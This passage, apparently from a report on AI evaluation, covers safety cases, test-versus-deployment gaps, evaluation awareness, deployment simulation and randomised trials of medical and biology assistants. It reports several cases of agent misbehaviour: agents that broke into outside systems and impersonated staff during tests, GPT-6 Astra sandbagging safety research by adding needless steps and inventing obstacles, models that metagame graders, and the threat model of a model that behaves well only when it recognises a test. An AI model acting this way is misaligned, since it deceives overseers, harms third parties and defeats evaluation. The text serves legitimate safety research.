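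*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, proposes a way to defend the claim that a system is unable to cause unacceptable harm. A red team first lists the ways in which people or the system itself could cause such harm. The team then designs simpler tasks that any system capable of those plans should be able to do. The system has to fail these tasks even after being trained to do them. The developer must also justify three assumptions: that such training reliably brings out an ability, that the system won't acquire the ability later, while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as the users at thinking of dangerous plans.

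OpenAI made a claim of this kind in 2025, when it released models that anyone could download and modify. Before the release, it trained private versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even these versions did not reach the High level in its risk framework for biological, chemical or cyber risks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that the training did improve performance, especially in biology, though on average the model performed below OpenAI's o3. The improvement supports Barnett and Thiergart's warning, since tests of the ordinary version would have understated what the model could do, but it also shows that the stronger method could find abilities those tests missed. The researchers accepted that the release might still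 add some new biological risk.

The auditing game on hidden abilities provides a positive control for this method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both faulty models. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than those a model withholds on its own. The method also requires someone who can write a correct answer, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can do this for a kind of attack that no human has discovered. There is also no existing model to serve as a positive control for an ability that would be new to the world.

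So a developer can support a claim limited to what was tested, such as "a skilled team with this budget and these methods could not get the model to do these tasks". Such a claim weakens as methods improve. A developer can retest and withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities to stop being central as models improve. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show instead that safeguards will keep people from using it to do unacceptable harm.

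### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as calling it an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended.

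In August, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unsanctioned actions involving real external systems during permissive cyber tests by UK researchers. In October, agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI says in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that the agents did not access any private data.

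Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, explains that tests of agents carry this risk because an agent that fails, unlike ordinary software, looks for another way to reach its goal, and that way may lead out of the test. Evaluators may also have switched off some safeguards to see what the agent would do without them. Lu recommends relaxing safeguards only inside an outer barrier that stays fully in force. For example, a rule that blocks all traffic to the public internet works even if nobody understands the agent's plan. Evaluators can let an agent continue after it breaks through an inner barrier, to see what it tries next, but should stop the test if it threatens the outer one, because shutting the agent down can't undo what it has already done to someone else's system.

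This limits how realistic a test can safely be. The most realistic test of an agent that works on the open internet would run there, exposing people who never agreed to take part to some of the risk. Evaluators can partly replace such a test with one built from copies of real material. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had Petri build its test scenarios from real instructions, tool descriptions and code. Their measure of how well the resulting conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on the tasks did not change significantly, so in this case the less realistic audits had produced much the same result.

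## Comparing behaviour under test with behaviour in real use

Kissane and colleagues compared ordinary audits with more realistic ones, but both were still audits. Testing premise 5, that a system behaves in deployment as it does under test, requires a comparison with real use. Researchers at OpenAI published one in November 2026. They found that behaviour was worse under test than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear.

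### A test on which models did worse than in real work

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) covers six models working as agents on long tasks. During each task, the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. The researchers compared success rates in a safety test with those in real sessions that called for a comparable decision.

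The test measures whether agents respect warnings, and the real cases came from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to the news site Infobae. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search that text for remarks about tests. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. The model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Agents succeeded in 46.1% of runs overall. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where their reasoning correctly named the purpose as respecting warnings, and in 22.8% where it named the opposite purpose, resisting malicious instructions planted in the material.

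For example, an agent tidying an old project might find a note saying not to delete a certain folder because the payroll system still reads from it. In a real project, the agent would leave the folder alone. In a test, it may delete the folder and fail because it suspects that someone planted the note to see whether it obeys stray text.

These percentages don't prove that wrong guesses cause failures, because a clumsily written warning might both look like an attack and be easy to overlook. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised success rates and naming the wrong one lowered them, both substantially. This is better evidence of a cause, but telling an agent that the test is about respecting warnings also comes close to telling it what to do.

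Infobae also reports that the researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the testers wrote harder cases than programmers usually encounter. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose had the largest gaps, which fits the explanation that wrong guesses caused the gap. But if every test run had succeeded as often as the runs with a correct guess, the overall score would have risen by only about 15 points, less than half of the largest gap.

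The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in production. If the test lowers every model's score by the same amount, their order doesn't change. For example, models that score 60%, 50% and 40% in a test that lowers scores by 20 points will score 80%, 70% and 60% in use. The order can change when the gap between test and use differs from model to model. With gaps as far apart as 10 and 37 points, a model that scores 60% in the test could reach 70% in use while one that scores 50% reaches 87%. A developer can therefore take a large difference between two test scores as a sign that one model is better, but can't tell from the scores how often either will ignore a warning in use.

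A test that makes models look worse than they are can cause harm. A developer who trains a model to score better on it might teach the model to obey anything that looks like a warning, including text that an attacker wrote.

### Tests on which models did better

There is also evidence for the common fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) said that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well when it did. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model called out the evaluators for testing it or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models.

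Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity and found that patterns representing ideas such as fake or suspicious content had grown stronger during training. These patterns were active when the model read emails designed to lure it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them as the model ran, a technique known as activation steering, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more.

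Even with the patterns suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement. Anthropic saw no sign of an intent to deceive and suspected that noticing a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent. If so, the test score still overstates how well the model behaves in conversations where nothing prompts it to think about ethics.

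Steering can act on a model's recognition of a test even when the model never puts it into words, but it can also disturb other things. For example, a pattern that represents suspicious content may also help a model notice a real scam. If that pattern is suppressed, the model might misbehave because it is less wary rather than because it believes the situation is real. Comparing the effect with that of suppressing random patterns rules out one other explanation, that any interference with the network makes behaviour worse. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card that reports this comparison. Suppressing one pattern that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation moderately increased misbehaviour, while suppressing random patterns had much smaller effects.

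*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes a 2025 study that Apollo ran with OpenAI. The researchers removed remarks about tests from the model's written reasoning, and covert misbehaviour rose. This kind of edit tests the effect of the written remark, but the model may still recognise the test without writing so, in which case the result would understate the importance of awareness. The deleted text may also have contained a thought about honesty, in which case the result would overstate the importance of awareness.

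### Guessing what earns a good grade

The two sets of results are consistent if recognising a test can either raise or lower a model's score. Most models can work out that nobody wants them to blackmail an executive, so recognising that test raises their scores. A test with a stray warning in a code file is harder to interpret, and a model that misreads it scores lower.

OpenAI's March 2026 post on "metagaming" describes a broader concept that covers both cases. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a model, it means reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored when the task doesn't raise the subject. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in use, and its guesses about grading can be wrong. For example, it might recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse a dangerous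 instruction, yet wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience.

A model can behave well because it expects someone to check. In one of OpenAI's examples, the instructions told a model not to use code for its intermediate calculations. The model considered breaking the rule, reasoned that someone could inspect the record, and decided to comply. A grader would record a pass, but this is evidence only about situations in which the model expects someone to look.

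An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on a visible grader. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them broken in ways that reward cheating. The model still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by saying that someone would grade its work and making the grader easy to see. A safety test with an obvious grader would therefore overstate how much harm this model does in ordinary chat, while a test without one would miss what it might do for an employer that scores its agents' work.

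### Measuring awareness

Researchers mainly find out whether a model recognises a test by asking it, reading its reasoning, or examining its internal activity.

Needham and colleagues used the first method in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' transcripts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers did somewhat better on chats and were almost perfect on agents' transcripts. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

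When there is too much reasoning for people to read, evaluators usually have another model grade it. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, uses a seven-point scale on which 4 or more counts as awareness. The grader is instructed to prefer a false alarm to a miss.

In the third method, researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the best probe for each of the six models examined, given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, would correctly identify which was which more than 70% of the time. This shows that information about the type of prompt is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it.

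The methods can produce very different results for the same system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied three measures to transcripts from GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. One monitor searched the reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and another searched it for metagaming.

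| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench coding problems | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

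The first measure captures what a model can tell when asked. The model that was asked relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The model that did the original work may never have considered the matter. The zeros for coding and mathematics are unsurprising because those aren't alignment tests. In the tests for cheating, the reasoning hardly ever mentioned an alignment test but discussed grading or oversight in three runs out of four, so the result depends heavily on the definition used.

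### What models leave unsaid

Counting how often a model says it is being tested is the easiest way to measure its awareness of tests, but probably gives too low a figure. Steering experiments suggest that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model mentions tests during evaluations and in live traffic, and treats a high rate as a warning that an evaluation looks contrived. It also cautions that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to study this unspoken awareness. The model infers from a prompt that it is in a test and leaves a marker in its output, but training has suppressed any mention of tests in its reasoning.

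Monitors can also miss what a model does write. OpenAI found that, as training went on, one model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be judging it. People had to read many transcripts to notice this.

When a model mentions being tested less often, the change is therefore hard to interpret. In one OpenAI test, a model must log values that exceed a limit while under pressure to falsify them. Between a late stage of training and the release of o3, metagaming in the model's reasoning fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned either to be honest for good reasons or to stop writing about graders. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell these explanations apart.

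Counting remarks can mislead in the other direction as well, since a model may mention a test and then act exactly as it would have anyway. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) accordingly distinguishes recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. For someone worried about harm, the last of these is the one to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes a direct measure, the safety validity gap:

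SVG = |S₁ − S₂|,

where S₁ and S₂ are a model's scores on some safety measure in two settings that mean the same thing but differ in how much they resemble a test. A control with harmless prompts, where the gap should be close to zero, checks that the method isn't producing gaps by itself. One drawback is that the absolute value hides the direction. A gap of 20 points would describe a model that behaves worse in use and one that behaves better, and a buyer would want to know which.

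### The trend across recent models

While OpenAI was training o3 for general capability, and not on alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Rates in later models have both risen and fallen. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that a version of GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested in 43% of samples, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16%. The newer model might recognise fewer tests or just mention them less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

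Anthropic's measure of evaluation awareness, which draws on models' internal activity, has risen. An investigator with tools for interpreting that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped something the audited model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the share of transcripts at that level was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the 43% figure should make them trust the audit's findings more or less.

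In its 2026 Risk Report, as described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment. Models may also understand more about how people monitor them than researchers think, which would reduce confidence that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing scenarios on real internal transcripts, but it admits that its measures of models' awareness are imperfect and intends to keep pursuing other lines of argument.

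### Deliberate underperformance

The Risk Report also covers sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Most of the evidence so far concerns harmful behaviour, which a model may hide if it recognises a test. A model may also hide a skill in a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to avoid doing something that looks harmful, or to make developers more likely to release it or monitor it less.

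In one OpenAI test, a model answers questions after learning that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, the share of samples showing misbehaviour in this test rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Reasoning about evaluation increased over training when a high score would block deployment, but not when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block it. The incentive therefore seems to matter, not just the word "evaluation" in the instructions.

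In a more recent case, OpenAI's researchers noticed during real work that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, giving up on solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. They then built a test with matched pairs of coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when a task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the difference by half.

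In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no clear decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model finds such tasks suspect but doesn't want to refuse them openly. Whatever the motive, a company could wrongly conclude from a low score that the model lacks a skill. The matched pairs can reveal underperformance without evidence of the model's intentions, unless the model holds back equally on both versions.

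### Replaying real conversations

If artificial tests give themselves away, evaluators can start from conversations that people actually had. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they carried it out as follows:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Remove identifying details, keep everything up to the chosen message and discard what came later.
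2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Settle the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for grading them, then count how often each occurs. The result is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The researchers tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they finalised forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts used an update to the method made after the model's release.

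Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a common kind of safety test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past. Among the 13 misbehaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12, and the difficult prompts did so for seven. Across three releases, forecast rates correlated strongly with actual rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale).

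The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 out of 20 categories, and the researchers' planned statistical test found no overall advantage. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in eight out of 11 categories. Forecasts are most valuable in those cases, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

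The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the live service. If the two had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, the researchers also re-examined GPT-5.1, the release in which the behaviour first appeared, and concluded that the audit in step 3 would have found it in advance.

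Replayed conversations also look real to GPT-5.2, which judged 5.12% of them to be tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It metagamed and voiced awareness of being tested slightly less often in replays than in live use.

Agents are harder to simulate because the files, websites and other systems they act on have changed since the original session, and testing an unreleased model on the live systems would be too risky. Instead, a second model makes up the tools' replies. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in these replies can reveal the simulation. For example, an agent might see budget.csv in a folder listing, then get an error saying the file doesn't exist.

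Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff. They gave the simulating model the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real continuation from pairs containing one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. However, the simulator was also GPT-5.4, and a stronger model may detect differences that GPT-5.4 can't.

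Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so the researchers tried using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. That is still accurate enough for a rough independent check.

Like any test of limited size, a simulation will probably miss very rare failures. The main study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that uses the models directly. The simulation generates one reply at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up as a user and a new model respond to each other.

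### If a model only has to recognise real use

More realistic tests may not solve the problem, because a model could hide a fault without recognising every test. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when there were clear signs of real use. It would have reason to wait for those signs, since misbehaving in a test could expose it and waiting would only mean missing an opportunity. Apollo Research (2026) describes the underlying danger of a model that can deceive and recognise tests, appears benign under evaluation and then acts differently once deployed.

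The figures for GPT-5.2 show how easily a model could pass traditional tests while misbehaving in real use. Suppose a faulty model could distinguish test transcripts from real ones as well as GPT-5.2 does, and misbehaved only in conversations it classified as real. It would behave well in about 99% or more of traditional tests but in only about 5% of real conversations. Replayed conversations would expose it, because they are realistic enough that it would classify about 95% of them as real too and misbehave in them.

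A model could also misbehave only when it sees a sign that no test contains. If one real conversation in 10,000 has such a sign, a service with a million conversations a day would give the model about a hundred chances a day to misbehave. Replaying recorded conversations can still catch the model if the sign is in the text, since a sample of 100,000 would include about ten examples. It can't catch a model that waits for something a recording lacks, such as today's news or proof that a payment has gone through. The argument is strongest for agents with powerful tools, because a safe test can't include real consequences.

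One reply is that models seem unsure whether they are in a test or in real use. Those that Needham and colleagues tested classified interactions as tests too often, and a model that did so in real use would pass up many chances to misbehave. This is somewhat reassuring about frequent harms, but much less so about a harm that needs only one opportunity. Another reply is that present models don't appear to follow this strategy. OpenAI found and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT replies, and in none of these did the model show awareness that it was in deployment. But this evidence depends on what models write down, and a strategy of this kind would work best if the model wrote nothing about it. Live monitoring can also catch misbehaviour that no test provoked, though only after it has begun.

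A different reply is that a model's recognising a test does no damage if it would behave the same way without recognising it. cheema calls this evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its published principles for Claude, under which the model may say that it suspects a test but should act as if the consequences could be real. Evaluators can check for invariance without fooling the model, by strengthening or suppressing its internal signs of a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Unchanged behaviour would be strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those signs, but it might still respond to others that evaluators haven't found.

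## Trials with people using the system

A medical chatbot could behave the same way in tests and in real use and still not help people, because the outcome also depends on what they ask and what they do with the answers. To study that, researchers have to watch people use the system and compare them with people who don't have it.

### What random assignment adds

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the system. The groups should then be similar in age, skill, health and anything else that might affect the results, including things nobody measured. If the groups' results differ by more than luck would plausibly explain, the system is the likely cause. Comparing people who choose to use a chatbot with people who don't would be less informative, because those who choose to use one may already be sicker or more worried.

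The comparator is whatever the other group gets instead of the system. Having one makes a trial the most direct test of whether harm is lower with the system than with the alternative, as long as the comparator is an alternative that people really have. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of an AI symptom checker. The trial can show which version is most accurate, but not whether any of them is safer than an ordinary web search, because everyone in it used a language model.

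A trial can also measure outcomes that a grader can't learn from the model's answers alone, such as whether a patient recovered.

One weakness of these trials is that people usually know whether they have the AI, and those who expect it to help may try harder when they have it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, sometimes with an AI agent and sometimes without. They worked faster with the agent, but all five were co-authors of the study.

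### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied the kind of decision that the city's urgent-care chatbot has to help with. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms described in a short scenario. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

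The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
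| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, which matters more for safety, and participants overall were right 43% of the time. With 600 responses per group, chance alone can produce a difference of five or six percentage points, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation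 was.

Some of the models' knowledge did not come up in the conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

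Participants also lost accuracy when choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants because a model working alone received the whole scenario as the doctors had written it, and few patients would type out their medical history so completely. Part of the gap therefore reflects work the doctors had already done for the model.

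Across models and scenarios, how well people did was largely unrelated to the model's score on medical exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. MedQA is a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

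The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, doing better than real people on both. They were also far too uniform, with either all ten or none choosing the right level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. On the level of care, where simulated patients did ten points better, real people did only two or three points better. On naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' results. Evaluations with simulated customers, such as τ-bench, may have the same problem unless someone has checked the simulated customers against real ones.

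Nobody in the trial was ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better, or they might panic. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams, but say it is unclear whether the people using them would also do better.

### Clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients at the clinics see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who can still overrule it.

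*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in early 2025 that randomly gave about half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The abstract lists 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the raters saw only the notes and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. The largest reduction, 31.8%, was in history-taking errors, where fuller notes would help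 most. The raters' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only fair (0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

In the first month, the tool had less effect: the reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% and could easily have been due to chance (−3.0% to 11.1%). At first, clinicians left unresolved red signals in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose signals the software recorded but did not display. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and told them how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. A test of the signals alone would have missed much of this change.

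Patients did not clearly benefit. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

A later trial at Penda made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The trial counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group each case came from.

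The table combines the two studies. The error rates are approximate because they are worked out from the published reductions.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a treatment error (Korom and colleagues) | about 57% | about 49% |
| Visits with a diagnostic error (Korom and colleagues) | about 35% | about 29% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days (Korom and colleagues) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
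| Treatment failure within 14 days (Agweyu and colleagues) | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Death or hospitalisation (Agweyu and colleagues) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result is good evidence of a benefit or a harm. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics, with one clinic seeing 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the control group. The trial randomized 103 clinicians rather than the 9,691 patients, and such imbalances are common with so few units.

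The clinicians' notes did improve again. Clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). Reviewers judged about 92% of 1,000 red-signal outputs to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those visits. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving clinicians the tool, which a clinic needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. The effect of following all its advice could be quite different.

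### When one outcome stands in for another

Clinicians' errors are a surrogate outcome, one that researchers measure in place of the outcome people care about. Researchers use surrogates because they usually occur more often than the real outcome and can be observed sooner. A surrogate can mislead if improving it doesn't improve the real outcome, or makes it worse.

Doctors want to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, for example, partly to slow the spread of resistant bacteria, and prescriptions are easy to count. But a clinic could also cut prescriptions by withholding antibiotics from children who need them. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports a trial in Tanzania with 44,306 children, in which a decision aid cut the likelihood of an antibiotic prescription nearly threefold. The researchers also measured clinical failure,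 which did not increase. The fall in prescriptions alone could not have shown whether the change was good for the children.

In Nairobi, treatment errors, the surrogate, seem only weakly connected to patient outcomes, at least over a couple of weeks. Raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Most of the errors may have been harmless in the short run, or the patients may have had illnesses that clear up without treatment. Reducing errors could still prevent rare, severe harm or slow damage that a phone call after eight days would miss.

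Patients' reports and behavior can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines looked for care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted the unnecessary medicine and were content once they had it. A clinic that judged its care by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore reward bad prescribing.

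### Novices in a laboratory

The third trial concerns a harm that people might cause with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models make novices better at laboratory work that has both medical and dangerous uses. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have both leading models and the internet. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines. The trial therefore measured the models' marginal risk over the internet alone.

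Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing a core sequence of three tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models finished the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

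The interval is so wide because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, or about 31 and 14 people finishing. They calculate that, at the low rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the language models helped a little. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (0.74 to 2.62). The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because someone who fails an early step usually can't reach the later ones, so a small early lead carries through.

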